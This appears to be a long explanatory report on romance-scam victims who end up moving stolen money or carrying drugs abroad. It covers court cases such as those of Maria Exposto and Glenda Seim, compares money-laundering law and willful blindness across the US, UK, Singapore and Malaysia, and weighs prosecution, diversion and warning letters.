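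Some of the facts count against the pastor. A courier company will deliver documents from Lima to London for a modest fee, so the offer of a significant sum to carry them should have puzzled him. He had a financial motive, his wife had warned him against the trip, and he had ten mostly idle days in a hotel to think it over. He then accepted sealed packages from a stranger. His guilty plea is weaker evidence against him than it might seem. Martin explained that the quantity of cocaine determined the sentence, whatever the circumstances, and that his father pleaded guilty to get the shortest sentence in a range of six to nine years.

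His long history with Joy counts in his favor, because he would hardly have spent six years sending her money he needed for rent if he had suspected that she was a trafficker. Other scammers had cheated him before, so he was evidently easy to fool. The remark about airport security was also clever, because an honest lawyer might well have made it.

He may never have doubted that Joy existed or that the deed was hers, and still felt uneasy about the money she offered. The public account comes from his son, who was not there and wanted him home. His chats with Joy would be better evidence, like the messages Whitty read in her courier's case.

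### Courier cases from 2025 and 2026

Donna Nelson, an Indigenous community health leader from Australia, carried two kilograms of methamphetamine into Japan in a suitcase in January 2023. She expected to meet a man there whom she hoped to marry, but he never appeared, according to Newsday (2025). At her trial in December 2024, the judge accepted that the man had deceived her, but found that she had sensed something was wrong and that the suitcase might contain something illegal. The judge said there was room for "sympathy" and sentenced her to six years; prosecutors had asked for ten.

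The Tokyo High Court rejected Nelson's appeal in September 2025. National Indigenous Times' *Aboriginal health leader Donna Nelson loses appeal over drug smuggling conviction* reports that Whitty had submitted an expert opinion calling her a "blind mule" and arguing that it was hindsight bias to think she should have seen through the story, but the court dismissed this evidence on the first day. Nelson decided against going to the Supreme Court and chose to apply to serve her sentence in Australia, according to Bunch (2025), in *Indigenous health leader ends fight against Japan drug smuggling bust*. The trial judge and her defense agreed that a scammer had fooled her but disagreed about how much she had suspected.

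Spring Parks, a deaf 59-year-old from British Columbia, was in a South Korean jail awaiting trial in April 2026. CTV News' *How a BC romance scam victim is coping behind bars* reports that she was travelling to meet a man she loved, who allegedly told her to pick up a suitcase in South Africa on the way. It contained nearly four kilograms of methamphetamine. Her lawyer, Sean Hayes, said prosecutors did not believe anyone would be deceived into carrying so much. He said he had doubted her story too, until he read her messages.

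The prosecutors' doubt is reasonable, since a gang would be careful about trusting a confused stranger with such valuable cargo. But a deceived courier, like a deceived money mule, is less likely to steal the cargo than someone who knows what it is. The amount is also weak evidence of what the courier knew, because the courier did not choose it.

A Taiwanese man in his seventies collected a suitcase outside a hotel in Cambodia in March 2026 and flew to South Korea with 5.1 kilograms of methamphetamine, according to The Korea Times' *Taiwanese man sentenced to 6-year prison term in Korea for smuggling meth* (2026). He told a court in Busan that he thought the suitcase held security tokens, and that a British man had offered him $1 million to deliver them as part of a money laundering operation. The court found that he at least knew the suitcase might contain drugs and sentenced him to six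 years in prison.

By his own account, he believed he was helping with a crime other than drug smuggling. The court valued the drugs at about $378,000, less than half the fee he was promised. No trafficker would pay that much to move them. If the offer was real, it would have made sense only to someone who did not know what he was carrying or had not thought it through.

Some people arrested for carrying drugs are later acquitted or have their cases dropped. In November 2024 a South Korean court acquitted a 51-year-old woman who had brought cocaine from Brazil, hidden in hair removal products, after she received an email promising help to collect $10 million from an overseas bank account. The judges disagreed with the jury, according to Asia Business Daily's *Find 13 Billion Won in Overseas Account*. Suzana Thayer, a Canadian grandmother and romance scam victim, spent nearly nine months in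 a Hong Kong prison on drug charges before the authorities dropped the case, according to CTV News' *I wanted to collapse*.

A scam can also combine romance and work. Taiwan News describes an unemployed woman named Wu who met a man on social media. He paid for her to visit him in Thailand and said he could offer her work abroad. When she arrived, he was too busy to see her, but asked her to deliver "gifts" to clients in Taiwan for a fee. Officers found more than 30 packets of marijuana in her suitcase. Investigators thought she had not known about the drugs. It would be hard to classify her as either a girlfriend or an employee, and she may not have seen a difference, since partners do help each other find work.

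None of these couriers was American, which fits Brown's account of the shift, although their ages do not, since most of those whose ages were reported were over 50. Jason Tarnow, a Canadian lawyer who has represented other victims, told CTV News that he was seeing couriers of all ages, including young women, and that there was "a huge influx" of cases. His account comes from one lawyer's office, and reporters may also find the jailing of older people more newsworthy, which would make them overrepresented in the reports.

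### Comparing the tasks

| | Reshipping parcels | Collecting cash or a package | Carrying luggage abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Checking goods and attaching labels | Driving to an address | Traveling alone and coping with delays |
| Duration | Daily work, perhaps for a few weeks | An hour or two | Days or weeks, sometimes after years of contact |
| Likely discovery | Later, when a card owner or shop complains | At the door, or later through the app's records | At an airport, with the drugs in the courier's bag |
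| What a deceived helper must believe | The employer or partner is real and owns the goods | This is an ordinary pickup | The sender is honest, and there is a good reason to carry the package by hand |

None of these tasks takes much skill, and a man in a wheelchair could do the most dangerous one. They differ more in how much explanation the person doing them needs. Drivers routinely collect packages from strangers, so Hall needed no story. Receiving other people's laptops at home is more unusual, but a company name and a contract can make it look like a legitimate job. Few people would fly to Peru and wait ten days for two packages unless they already trusted the person asking or expected a lot of money.

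The seriousness of a crime is therefore a poor guide to how much grooming it takes. Arranging a pickup that ended in a killing took a few taps on a phone. Joy spent years grooming the pastor, but she was collecting his money for most of that time, so those years were not only preparation for a flight.

The risks also arise at different times. A reshipping mule may send dozens of parcels before the first complaint reaches the police, so she has time to notice that something is wrong, but investigators also have a long record to ask her about. A drug courier may make only one trip, and discovery usually comes too late to turn back. The legal consequences don't match what each of them knew. Prosecutors declined to charge the Kent County woman, who had repeatedly forwarded stolen goods, while the pastor received a six-year sentence for two packages.

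### The couriers nobody caught

Nearly all known drug couriers came to light because they were arrested. In June 2026, police in Bangkok broke up a network that allegedly used a romance scam to recruit women as couriers. One courier, whom The Thaiger's *Nigerian men, Thai woman arrested in romance scam drug operation* calls Li, reportedly told police that she had carried drugs three times. If so, her earlier trips went unnoticed. After her latest trip, officers followed the deliveries and arrested two men and a woman. Tarnow said that it is rare for anyone except the courier to be caught.

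Even arrested couriers can be missing from the figures. Operation Cocoon had no record of the pastor until the Senate committee's tip line received information about him. Brown said his officers had certainly failed to identify others. He also said that some countries disclose so little about criminal cases that his agency judged who was still in prison mainly by who had not flown home.

Collins asked Brown whether he knew of couriers who had reached their destination without being stopped. Brown answered with the number intercepted, which was 144. Another 144 got through if officers caught half of all such couriers, and about 1,300 did if they caught one in ten. The testimony gives no basis for choosing between these rates, so we can't tell how dangerous a single trip is.

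The missing couriers probably also differ from the ones in prison. Officers stop people who fit a pattern, so they miss deceived travelers who don't. A courier who delivered the package may still believe that it contained a deed or a present for a banker, and has no reason to tell the police. Hao and colleagues avoided this problem in studying parcel mules by using the scammers' own websites, which recorded mules whether or not anyone had caught them. Researchers would need similar records from traffickers to learn how many deceived couriers come home.

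## When a deceived helper is guilty of a crime

Laundering and smuggling consist of ordinary acts, such as depositing a check or boarding a plane with a suitcase. A bank clerk who processes a transfer of stolen money, or an airline that flies a courier to Madrid, helps the criminals much as Carol did. The clerk and the airline usually differ from criminals in what they know, so most countries make a guilty state of mind part of the offense. Countries differ on which state of mind is enough, so a romance scam victim could be guilty in one country and innocent in another on the same facts.

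### What American prosecutors must prove

The main federal offense is in 18 U.S.C. § 1956, the U.S. Code's *Laundering of monetary instruments* provision. Under the text in force in November 2026, a typical case against a mule requires proof that:

- the money in fact came from one of the crimes the statute specifies;
- the accused knew that it came from "some form of unlawful activity"; and
- the accused either meant to promote the crime or knew that the transaction was designed, at least in part, to hide something such as the money's source or owner.

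The accused must know that the money came from illegal activity, but does not need to know which crime produced it. A mule who thinks she is moving a drug dealer's money has the necessary knowledge even if the money was actually stolen from a widow, but a mule who thinks it is her fiancé's salary does not. A conspiracy charge requires the same knowledge. In *United States v. Kaodichimma Anyanwu* (2025), a federal appeals court explained that the government had to prove both that the defendant knew the money came from illegal activity and that he knowingly joined the conspiracy.

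Dana, who helped her lover hide his savings from his former wife's lawyers, is sure she broke the law, and she may be guilty of helping to cheat a divorce court. But she thinks he earned the money honestly, so she lacks the knowledge that § 1956 requires. Ruth, who never suspected that anything was illegal, lacks it too.

Public statements often make the law sound stricter than this. James Barnacle of the FBI told CBS News that victims think they are handling their lover's business proceeds, and also that "they've committed bank fraud." Both can be true only if the victim knowingly deceived the bank, as some do. A woman who tells her bank that the deposits are a family loan, because her lover coached her to, is lying even if she thinks the money is clean, and lying to a bank can itself be a crime. According to the Department of Justice, a jury convicted Anthony Ibekie, one of the men who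 received Laura Kowal's $75,000, on counts that included making false statements to a bank.

### Willful blindness

If the law required actual knowledge, people could escape guilt by deliberately avoiding the truth. American courts address this through the doctrine of willful blindness, which the Supreme Court defined in a patent dispute over deep fryers.

SEB, a French company, had patented a fryer whose outside stayed cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought one in Hong Kong without US patent markings and copied everything except the cosmetic features. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether its design infringed any patents, but didn't tell him it was a copy. He did not find SEB's patent, and Pentalpha started selling its version.

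In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), which FindLaw reproduces, eight of the nine justices held that a jury could find that Pentalpha had blinded itself to the infringement. They set two requirements:

1. The accused must believe that there is a high probability that a fact exists.
2. The accused must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact.

The justices wanted to keep the doctrine of willful blindness narrow. A lower court had accepted "deliberate indifference" to a "known risk" as a form of knowledge, but the Supreme Court rejected that test while upholding the result. Willful blindness requires more than recklessness, which is knowing of a substantial and unjustified risk and going ahead anyway, or negligence, which is not knowing of such a risk when one should have. The case was civil, but the Court took the doctrine from criminal law, and several federal appeals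 courts have since used its definition in criminal cases.

Martin received deposits from three strangers, including one marked "for your hospital bill." Whether he was willfully blind depends partly on how likely he thought it was that the money was stolen. The Court put no number on "high probability." If he thought the chance was one in four, he was reckless but not willfully blind. If he thought theft was by far the most likely explanation, he meets the first requirement for willful blindness.

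The second requirement is harder to apply. Martin thought of calling the bank but didn't, and it is not obvious that this counts as a "deliberate action." The defendant in *United States v. Olla* (also on FindLaw), a case about romance fraud money, raised this point, arguing that the government could point only to questions he had not asked. The appeals court answered that failing to act or investigate can count if the evidence indicates that the defendant was deliberately keeping himself ignorant. It also said that it could uphold his conviction on actual knowledge alone, so his case did not depend on this point.

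On that reading, Martin's reason for not calling matters most. He was afraid of what he would hear, and that counts against him. If he had been busy, he would look merely careless. But almost everyone who is reckless has failed to ask about something, so a court that too readily treats a failure to ask as enough will convict people the Supreme Court meant to exclude.

Love also makes the evidence harder to interpret. It is difficult to think of an innocent reason for Pentalpha to hide the copying from its own lawyer. A woman who hides her fiancé from her daughter may be avoiding the truth about his money, but she may also be embarrassed or keeping a promise to him, since scammers ask for secrecy. Many victims do ask questions, but they ask the scammer, who is the person they trust most and has an answer ready. That is a poor way to check his story, but it is still an attempt to find out whether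 it is true.

Some people are like Jean, who half knew that her online lover did not exist. If she had been moving money for him, a jury would have had to decide what she thought was probable at the time of each transfer, and she might not have been able to tell them.

Someone who sincerely believes a false explanation, however foolish, is not willfully blind. She does not think that a crime is highly probable, so she fails the first requirement. The foolishness of the explanation matters only as evidence, because a jury is less likely to accept that anyone believed a ridiculous story.

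Ignored warnings are also evidence of a helper's state of mind. When a bank tells a customer that her deposits are stolen, she may believe it, and then she knows the money is stolen. She may half believe it and decide not to look into it, which is close to the classic case of willful blindness. Or she may think the bank has made a mistake. That becomes less plausible when a second bank and a police officer tell her the same thing, but it remains possible, and prosecutors must disprove it beyond a reasonable doubt.

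### Suspicion in Britain, negligence in Singapore

The UK's Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 sets a lower threshold by making it an offense to take part in an arrangement that one knows or suspects will help another person keep, use or control the proceeds of crime. The maximum sentence is 14 years. In *R v Da Silva* (2006), the English Court of Appeal said that suspecting something means thinking there is a more than fanciful possibility that it is true, and that a vague feeling of unease is not enough. Martin's one in four would easily meet that test, and prosecutors would not need to show that he had avoided finding out the truth.

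The Act also gives a defense to people who report their suspicion before moving the money and get official consent to go ahead. People who report afterwards also have a defense if they had a reasonable excuse for not reporting earlier and made the report on their own initiative and as soon as practicable.

Singapore goes further still. Since 2024, its main laundering law, the CDSA, has made rash and negligent laundering crimes, with maximum prison terms of five and three years respectively. Broadly, rash launderers suspect something is wrong with a transaction but go ahead without inquiring further, while negligent launderers miss warning signs that an ordinary, reasonable person would have noticed. A court could therefore convict even Ruth, who suspected nothing, if it thought a reasonable person would have wondered why a client abroad had to pay her fiancé through her account.

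| | United States | United Kingdom | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, who suspects nothing | Not guilty | Not guilty | Possibly guilty of negligent laundering |
| Martin, who avoids asking | Guilty only if he thought crime highly probable and chose not to find out | Guilty if he saw a real possibility of crime | Probably guilty of rash laundering |
| Dana, who thinks the money is honest | Not guilty of laundering | Not guilty of laundering | Possibly guilty of negligent laundering |
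| Paul, who knows it is stolen | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |

Paul's fear of the scammer would probably not be a legal defense. American and English courts generally accept duress only when someone has threatened death or serious injury, and the scammer threatened to send photos to Paul's daughter. Kowal, who expected to die if she stopped, would have had a better argument, though a court would also have asked why she could not go to the police.

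Singapore has also added caning to its penalties for scam offenses committed from December 30, 2025, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of the Criminal Law (Miscellaneous Amendments) Act 2025* (2025). Scammers, and members or recruiters of scam syndicates, receive six to 24 strokes. Courts may order up to 12 strokes for mules. Mules include people who hand over bank accounts, SIM cards or their credentials for Singpass, the national digital identity system, according to Sun (2025), in *Law passed for scammers, mules, to be caned*.

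On April 29, 2026, the Singapore Police Force announced the first caning sentence for a money mule (*First money mule to be caned for involvement in investment scam*, 2026). According to the announcement, caning applies to "certain money-laundering offences," so some careless mules may not risk it. Singapore does not cane women, or men over 50, so its courts could have imprisoned Kowal or the pastor from Maine but not caned them.

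### Maria Exposto

Drug laws often put more of the burden of proof on the accused. Nearly everyone caught with drugs in a suitcase denies knowing about them, and prosecutors have trouble proving that they knew. Under Malaysia's Dangerous Drugs Act 1952, courts therefore presume that a person with custody or control of a bag containing drugs possessed them and knew what they were, unless that person proves the opposite. Courts separately presume that anyone who possesses more than a set quantity is a trafficker.

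Maria Exposto, a grandmother from Sydney, was carrying 1,142.8 grams of methamphetamine at Kuala Lumpur's airport on December 7, 2014. Malaysian law presumes that a person caught carrying drugs knew about them, so a defendant in her position has to prove that she didn't. The penalty for trafficking at the time was death.

She was in love with "Captain Daniel Smith," supposedly a widowed American special forces soldier, whom she had never met. According to The Conversation, she left Australia to sign documents that would let him retire and marry her. Smith did not appear when she got to Shanghai, but a stranger gave her a bag with drugs inside the lining and asked her to take it to Melbourne. Gulf Times' *Australian granny escapes death in Malaysia drugs case* reports that while changing planes in Kuala Lumpur, she went through immigration by mistake and then offered her bags to customs for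 inspection.

The High Court acquitted her in December 2017. The trial judge accepted that Smith had groomed her for more than two years and tricked her into carrying the drugs. The criminologist Cassandra Cross wrote in SBS's *The Sydney grandmother who faces the death penalty* that this was the first time a judge had recognized romance fraud and acquitted the accused.

Prosecutors appealed, and in 2018 the Court of Appeal convicted Exposto and sentenced her to death. The court treated her case as a routine one of a courier claiming innocence, and concluded that she had behaved innocently at the airport only to avoid detection.

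On November 26, 2019, Malaysia's highest court, the Federal Court, acquitted her again. The five judges found the conviction unsafe and held that she was an innocent carrier who did not know about the drugs, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Aussie grandma accused of drug trafficking escapes the gallows* (2019). Chief Justice Tengku Maimun Tuan Mat gave written reasons the following March, summarized by Malay Mail (2020). She wrote that Exposto had loved Smith and trusted him completely, that her conduct was consistent with innocence, and that the Court of Appeal had no grounds to overturn the trial judge's findings. She also rejected willful blindness, because nothing had looked even remotely suspicious to Exposto.

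The higher courts drew opposite conclusions from Exposto's volunteering for a search at customs. She was only changing planes and did not need to pass through Malaysian customs, so a smuggler who knew what she was carrying would have had strong reason to stay in the transit area, although a clever one might volunteer for a search to look honest. The Court of Appeal's reasoning would also make innocence very hard to show, because travelers could be suspected whether they were nervous or calm.

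The Federal Court's remark that nothing was suspicious is harder to accept, because a fiancé who fails to turn up and a stranger with a bag would worry most people. The finding that she trusted Smith completely is a better reason to acquit her. It explains why she was not worried.

The law changed between Exposto's conviction and her final appeal. In April 2019, nine Federal Court judges struck down section 37A of the Act, which had let prosecutors use one presumption to support another. The section allowed a conviction even where a reasonable doubt might exist, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Apex court strikes out double presumptions for drug trafficking convictions* (2019). Tengku Maimun was one of the nine judges, according to the Federal Court of Malaysia's *Alma Nuda Atenza v Public Prosecutor*. Prosecutors could still use each presumption separately, and Tengku Maimun later based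 her reasons for acquitting Exposto on the evidence about what Exposto believed. Malaysia ended the mandatory death penalty in 2023, but judges can still impose death for drug trafficking.

The Japanese judge who convicted Donna Nelson, whose story was similar, found that she had sensed her suitcase might contain something illegal. An American court applying *Global-Tech* would probably not consider that finding enough to convict her, since thinking that a bag might contain something illegal is much weaker than thinking that it very probably does.

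### Jennifer Gosha

Jennifer Gosha was dating Ibekie in person near Chicago, though he was not the Nigerian doctor he claimed to be. She told CBS News that she believed him because he drove a Mercedes, wore a Rolex and had a "phenomenal" house. Meeting him gave her better reasons to trust him than an online persona could have, but also more chances to find out how he made his money.

In January 2024, Gosha, an Iraq war veteran, went to court to plead guilty. She backed out when the judge explained that the plea would make her a felon and could harm her Post Office pension. She faced up to 30 years in prison, and told CBS News that she "didn't 'play a part in it' knowingly." Later that year, she pleaded guilty to wire fraud and making false statements to a federal agent.

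No jury decided what Gosha knew. Wire fraud requires an intent to defraud, so her guilty plea contradicts her interview. A plea is a formal admission and deserves more weight than a statement to a reporter, but someone facing 30 years in prison may plead guilty to avoid the risk of a trial. Her other offense, lying to an agent, doesn't prove that she knew about the fraud, because a person who moved money innocently can still lie out of panic. The undercover agents' secret recordings might have been better evidence of what she knew if the case had gone to trial.

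The judge could still treat her more leniently than the two men, and gave her probation and them long prison terms. Her lawyer, Patrick Boyle, told CBS News that the judge had recognized both the "terrible damage inflicted upon the victims" and "the great disparity in Ms. Gosha's relative culpability." Boyle had reason to present the judge's remarks favorably, but the sentences support his account. She avoided prison, but her felony conviction will remain after her probation ends.

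### Prosecution or diversion

The first argument for prosecuting mules is the harm done to the people whose money they move. Alan lost $50,000 regardless of what Carol believed. The Department of Justice points out that even unwitting mules enable fraudsters to harm others. One of the four victims who testified against Ibekie was a retired dentist in his seventies with early-onset dementia.

Supporters of prosecution also want to deter future mules, which is the reason the Singapore Police Force's *Caning for Scams and Scams-related Offences* gives for the new punishment. They worry, too, that mules can easily claim ignorance. If a romance were an automatic defense, a gang could tell its paid mules to keep fake love letters on their phones.

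The threat of punishment cannot deter people from a crime they do not know they are committing. Ruth thinks she is doing her fiancé a favor, so she has no reason to look up the penalty for money laundering. Penalties do seem able to deter people like Martin, for whom the prospect of prison is a reason to call the bank. The deterrence argument therefore supports punishing those who suspect something, but gives much less support to a negligence offense that could reach Ruth. Singapore has had caning for mules for less than a year, too short a time to show whether it deters anyone.

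It is reasonable to worry that some mules will falsely claim they were deceived, but courts can check such claims against the mule's messages with the scammer. Two years of daily messages, including replies and quarrels, are much harder to invent than a few love letters. Checking them takes investigators time, which is a problem when a police force has hundreds of suspected mules.

*Federal Agents Warn of an Alarming New Trend*, from cryptocriminaldefenselawyer, proposes a national "Money Mule Pretrial Diversion Program" that would move the cases of American romance scam victims out of the ordinary criminal process. A victim would accept a period of probation-like supervision, might repay some of the losses, and would have no criminal record at the end. The author is a defense lawyer with an interest in leniency, but the proposal is fairly modest, since federal prosecutors can already divert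 defendants and the victim would still be held accountable.

Diversion suits Martin better than Ruth. Ruth has committed no federal laundering offense, so she should not need to accept supervision to avoid a charge that ought to fail, though a frightened innocent person might accept it anyway. Many of these victims have already lost everything to the scammer, so if diversion required full restitution, it would be open mainly to those with money left. The program would have to base payments on what people could afford.

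Prosecutors can reply that they already do something like this informally. Natalie Reda, a retired postal inspector, told CBS News that she began with a warning and mentioned criminal charges only as a possibility if she had to come back. Thousands of people get warning letters that take the same approach. But informal leniency depends on who investigates. The woman in Kent County who forwarded stolen laptops faced no charges, while the woman in Utah spent three nights in jail. Under a written program, both would at least know what to expect.

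Cross has compared romance fraud with domestic violence and argues that discussion of the fraud should move away from the victim's culpability. One could take this to mean the law should treat victims who become money mules as exploited people, much as it treats victims of human trafficking. The Council of Europe's anti-trafficking convention requires its members to make it possible to spare trafficking victims punishment for crimes they were compelled to commit.

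Compulsion is the difficult part of the comparison. Nobody compelled Exposto to carry the bag, and she needed no special protection because she did not know what was in it. A rule for exploited people would most help those who know they are moving stolen money and are afraid to stop, as Kowal may have been. The strongest objection to such a rule is that the people whose savings a frightened mule passes on are victims too. Their losses are a good reason to help them recover the money, but do not by themselves justify imprisoning the mule.

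### Reporting the scam

This dispute matters to anyone deciding whether to go to the police. WSB-TV's *Local woman reports romance scam* (2026) describes a woman from Sandy Springs, Georgia, who met a man calling himself Yusuf on a Muslim dating app. They exchanged prayers every morning and night. He told her about his money troubles and persuaded her to accept payments from his "side gigs" through Zelle, a service for sending money between bank accounts. He then wanted her to move the money through Cash App, another payment service, and convert it to bitcoin.

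Her bank closed her accounts. When she reported the scam, a detective told her Yusuf had used her as a money mule, and police said she might have committed a crime. The station's report did not mention any charge. She said she thought she was handling a poor man's wages, and handling money in that belief would not be laundering under § 1956.

In the same story, FBI agent Daniel Polk urged victims to report quickly, because agents may be able to help recover money if they hear within a couple of days. A mule's report is especially useful because she knows where the money went next. But telling the police where it went means admitting that she sent it. A careful lawyer would probably advise her to say nothing until they had discussed it, and that delay might use up the time agents have to help recover the money.

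Victims already have other reasons to keep quiet. The Conversation notes that many hide some or all of what happened because they expect friends and family to think they're stupid. Mark Solomon, who heads an association of financial crime investigators, told CBS News that police turn away some victims who do come forward. Nobody seems to have measured how many more stay silent because they fear being charged, and the Georgia woman did come forward. But anyone in her position who saw the story would learn that asking the police for help can make them a suspect.

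The British defense for people who report promptly on their own initiative is one way to reduce that fear. American prosecutors could offer a narrower protection, called use immunity, by promising not to use a mule's first report as evidence against her. It would not protect a professional who called the police the day before an expected arrest, because prosecutors could still rely on bank records, messages and other witnesses.

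## Why victims carry on after being warned

American agents sometimes find out about a deceived drug courier before the trip begins. Brown, the Homeland Security Investigations official who described Operation Cocoon to the Senate, testified that his agency had warned elderly couriers who then booked travel anyway and were caught by foreign police with drugs in their luggage. Agents did persuade the 97-year-old man to stay home. Brown did not say how many people they had warned, so his testimony doesn't show which outcome is more common.

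Daniel Seibert, the Arizona man whom agents stopped in Atlanta, falls somewhere between the two. He accepted the agents' warning, gave up the trip, and said they had treated him respectfully. But in an interview shown to the Senate Special Committee on Aging, he told a Senate staff member that he thought he had since sent a couple of hundred dollars to other people who emailed him asking for money.

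Money mules have more chances than couriers to ignore a warning because their work can go on for years. Natalie Reda, a retired postal inspector who always began by warning mules, told CBS News that they often "keep doing it."

### A warning the victim already expected

Traffickers tell couriers not to believe anyone who approaches them as law enforcement, according to Brown. If a victim tells a romance scammer that an officer has been in touch, the scammer claims to be the police and says the two of them should continue working together.

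A warning is good evidence of fraud only if it is more likely to come when the lover is fake than when he is real. Suppose the persona has said for months that jealous relatives and suspicious officials will try to separate the couple. The victim now expects a warning either way, so she learns very little from it, and the persona looks perceptive for having predicted it.

Scammers also impersonate officials, which makes genuine officers harder to believe. Seibert had received emails supposedly from senators, the tax agency and a Federal Reserve Bank, and was unsure whether some of them were real. A victim who refuses to believe a federal agent on the phone may be following the standard advice about strangers who claim to work for the government.

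Scammers also treat a victim's doubts as a personal failing. Victor Stemberger, a Virginian in his seventies, was expecting a $10 million inheritance from men who said they worked with Nigeria's finance ministry. In 2018 he wrote to them that he was suspicious and wanted to be sure nobody he met abroad would demand money. One of them accused him of being "full of rage," according to the New York Times report *ICE Meant to Capture Drug Lords* (2021).

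### What stopping would cost

Someone who accepts that her lover is fake loses the relationship at once. Western Australian officers who visit victims at home told Community News' *Scammers target vulnerable* that breaking the news was like telling someone a loved one had died. The loss may be worse than a bereavement in one respect, because a victim who talks about it risks being called stupid.

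A victim who accepts the warning also loses the hope of getting her money back. As long as she believes the scammer, she can think of the money as a loan or an investment. Accepting the warning turns a possible loss into a certain one. That loss grows with every payment, so later warnings are harder to accept. Some people go to great lengths to avoid the loss. Linda Matson of Ohio admitted lying to a federal agent about a missing teenager to try to recover cash that postal inspectors had intercepted on its way to romance scammers, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Ohio woman admits lying about St. Louis romance scam*.

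A mule has another reason to resist the warning, because believing it means admitting that she has handled stolen money. An officer who stresses prosecution may frighten her into stopping, but may also confirm what a blackmailing scammer has been telling her.

Fear of arrest can also send people to the police. A woman named Crenshaw received a $100,000 check from her online partner. She told AARP that she did not want to face money laundering charges and that her best friend urged her to report it. The officers "blew me off," she said. She then called the bank that had issued the check, which told her the account was legitimate. This was true, because the woman who wrote the check was another victim.

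### Jean Booth

Jean, who half knew that her online lover Donnie did not exist, is Jean Booth. Linderman (2026), in *'I want to cry, I want to vomit'*, an Associated Press investigation, draws on a year of reporting and more than 10,000 messages. Booth was 43, recently divorced and newly laid off when Donnie, supposedly a paratrooper with a young daughter, wrote to her on Match in January 2025. The evidence against him kept getting better:

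| 2025 | What Booth learned | Donnie's answer | What she sent afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | He asked for money, as her best friend had warned her he might | She should apologize for doubting him | $7,800 |
| March | Her sisters and friends told her he was a scammer | They were the people who had supported her unhappy marriage | $3,500, then $7,600 |
| April | His photographs were on a stranger's Facebook page | Someone was using his pictures | About $9,000 |
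| Late April | He had another girlfriend, Elizabeth, whom Booth met | Elizabeth was crazy, and he had left her for Booth | $5,000, and more later |

Booth did most of what public advice recommends. She searched for the man's photographs online, contacted someone who followed him on Instagram, joined a support group for romance scam victims and reported him to the police. A friend who worked in information security ran a background check and found almost no trace of him. This reassured her, because he had said that he was in special operations and had to keep personal details off the internet.

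More information would probably not have helped her much. Donnie had invited her to live in his home, so by late April she had not looked for another, and she would have nowhere to live from May 1. If he was a fraud, she had lost her home as well as her boyfriend. She sent more than $90,000 over 237 days, and it was Donnie who pulled away, after she had run out of money.

Elizabeth moved other people's money, but there is no sign that Booth did. For weeks Donnie had been sending Elizabeth money and telling her to deposit it in an account belonging to his daughter's supposed nanny, and $11,500 from Booth had arrived on the day Elizabeth and Booth met. The supposed nanny told the AP that she had once been in a relationship with Donnie too, and denied any part in the scam.

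Booth was therefore in the same position as Alan, who wired his savings to a stranger, and Elizabeth in the same position as Carol, who passed the money on. Unlike Alan and Carol, Booth and Elizabeth sat on a couch together and compared stories. Within weeks Booth was wondering whether Elizabeth was really a victim.

A few days after that meeting, a man phoned Elizabeth, told her there was a warrant for her arrest and sent her to Walmart to buy $700 in gift cards. The cashier told her to hang up because it was a scam. Elizabeth changed her phone number, which also ended her contact with Donnie. She had believed in Donnie for almost a year, but she had no attachment to the caller, and the cashier's remark seems to have been enough to convince her that the call was a scam. She may also have been quicker to suspect fraud because she had just learned about Donnie.

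Reporters have more reason to follow a victim who stays in contact with the scammer than one who blocks the scammer after the first warning. Booth's case shows that a victim can resist a lot of evidence, but it doesn't show how common this is.

### Glenda Seim

Glenda Seim, a widow from Kirkwood, Missouri, ignored warnings for years while moving money for a man she had never met. He told her in 2014 that he was an American with business interests in Nigeria and could not leave until he paid various fees. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Kirkwood resident pleads guilty for identity theft* (2021), she first sent him money from her pension and Social Security. He then had electronics mailed to her, which she pawned for him.

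When this did not raise enough, Seim began receiving wire transfers from strangers, depositing fraudulent checks and accepting unemployment benefits in other people's names. One check, for $100,000, came from the retirement account of another romance scam victim. Seim kept some of the money. By February 2021 she had attempted transactions worth between $550,000 and $1.5 million.

The woman described in *Elderly Fraud Victim Turned Money Mule Gets Probation* (Krull, 2022) opened at least eight bank accounts. Wire transfer companies, banks, local police and federal officers all warned her, and banks closed her accounts. "I didn't listen to anyone else but my love," she said in a public service video she later made with the FBI and other agencies.

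Seim changed her mind after prosecutors had charged her, when her public defender went through the man's lies with her step by step. In St. Louis Public Radio's *How a Kirkwood octogenarian became an international money mule* (2022), the prosecutor, Tracy Berry, repeated the defender's account of seeing "the light go on." Seim pleaded guilty to two counts of identity theft. She received five years' probation and was ordered to repay her victims.

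Krull reports that officials had told Seim for years that she was breaking the law. The defender showed her that the man had deceived her. This difference may matter because Huhn found that some mules accept that the transfers are criminal but deny that the romance is a scam. Telling them the transfers are illegal does not challenge the belief that keeps them making the transfers.

Other explanations are possible. The defender was on Seim's side and could take her time, and an indictment is harder to dismiss than a bank clerk's advice. The story is also secondhand, and a defendant awaiting sentence has good reason to show that she now understands. Prosecutors cited Seim's remorse when they asked for probation.

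### Warning letters to mules

A typical American warning letter tells a suspected mule to stop and briefly explains how the fraud works. Agencies often ask her to sign for it. The COPS Office, the part of the Justice Department that supports local policing, states that the "vast majority" of recipients stop moving money for fraud schemes, but it gives no figures and describes no comparison with mules who received no letter.

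Many recipients of warning letters would probably have stopped anyway. Most of the mules Krebs interviewed handled only one transfer, so almost none of them would have moved money again after a letter, even if they hadn't read it. Agencies also can't count mules who carry on undetected.

Reda's experience that mules often continue does not necessarily contradict the COPS Office, because she was describing people in romance schemes she had investigated in person. They were probably more committed than the average recipient of a warning letter.

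Huhn drafted a warning letter for romance scam victims as part of his thesis, *Laundering Love*. The letter was meant to inform them about the scam as well as warn them against acting as money mules, which fits his finding about what such mules believe. His summary of the thesis does not mention any test of the letter.

An agency could test Huhn's letter by randomly sending it to some suspected romance mules and the standard letter to others, then comparing what share of each group opened new accounts or received more suspicious payments over the following year. Everyone would still get a warning. If Huhn is right about what these mules believe, the share should be lower among those who got his letter.

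### Project Sunbird

The best figures on warning letters come from Western Australia, where Project Sunbird began writing to suspected fraud victims in March 2013. Most recipients were sending their own money abroad, so the results apply only indirectly to mules.

Police in Western Australia start with financial intelligence on transfers to Benin, Ghana, Nigeria, Sierra Leone and Togo. They and the state's consumer protection agency screen out ordinary payments, such as those African residents send to relatives in their home countries, according to WA ScamNet, the agency's scam information service. The first warning letter goes to the household. If the payments continue, a more detailed letter goes to the sender by name.

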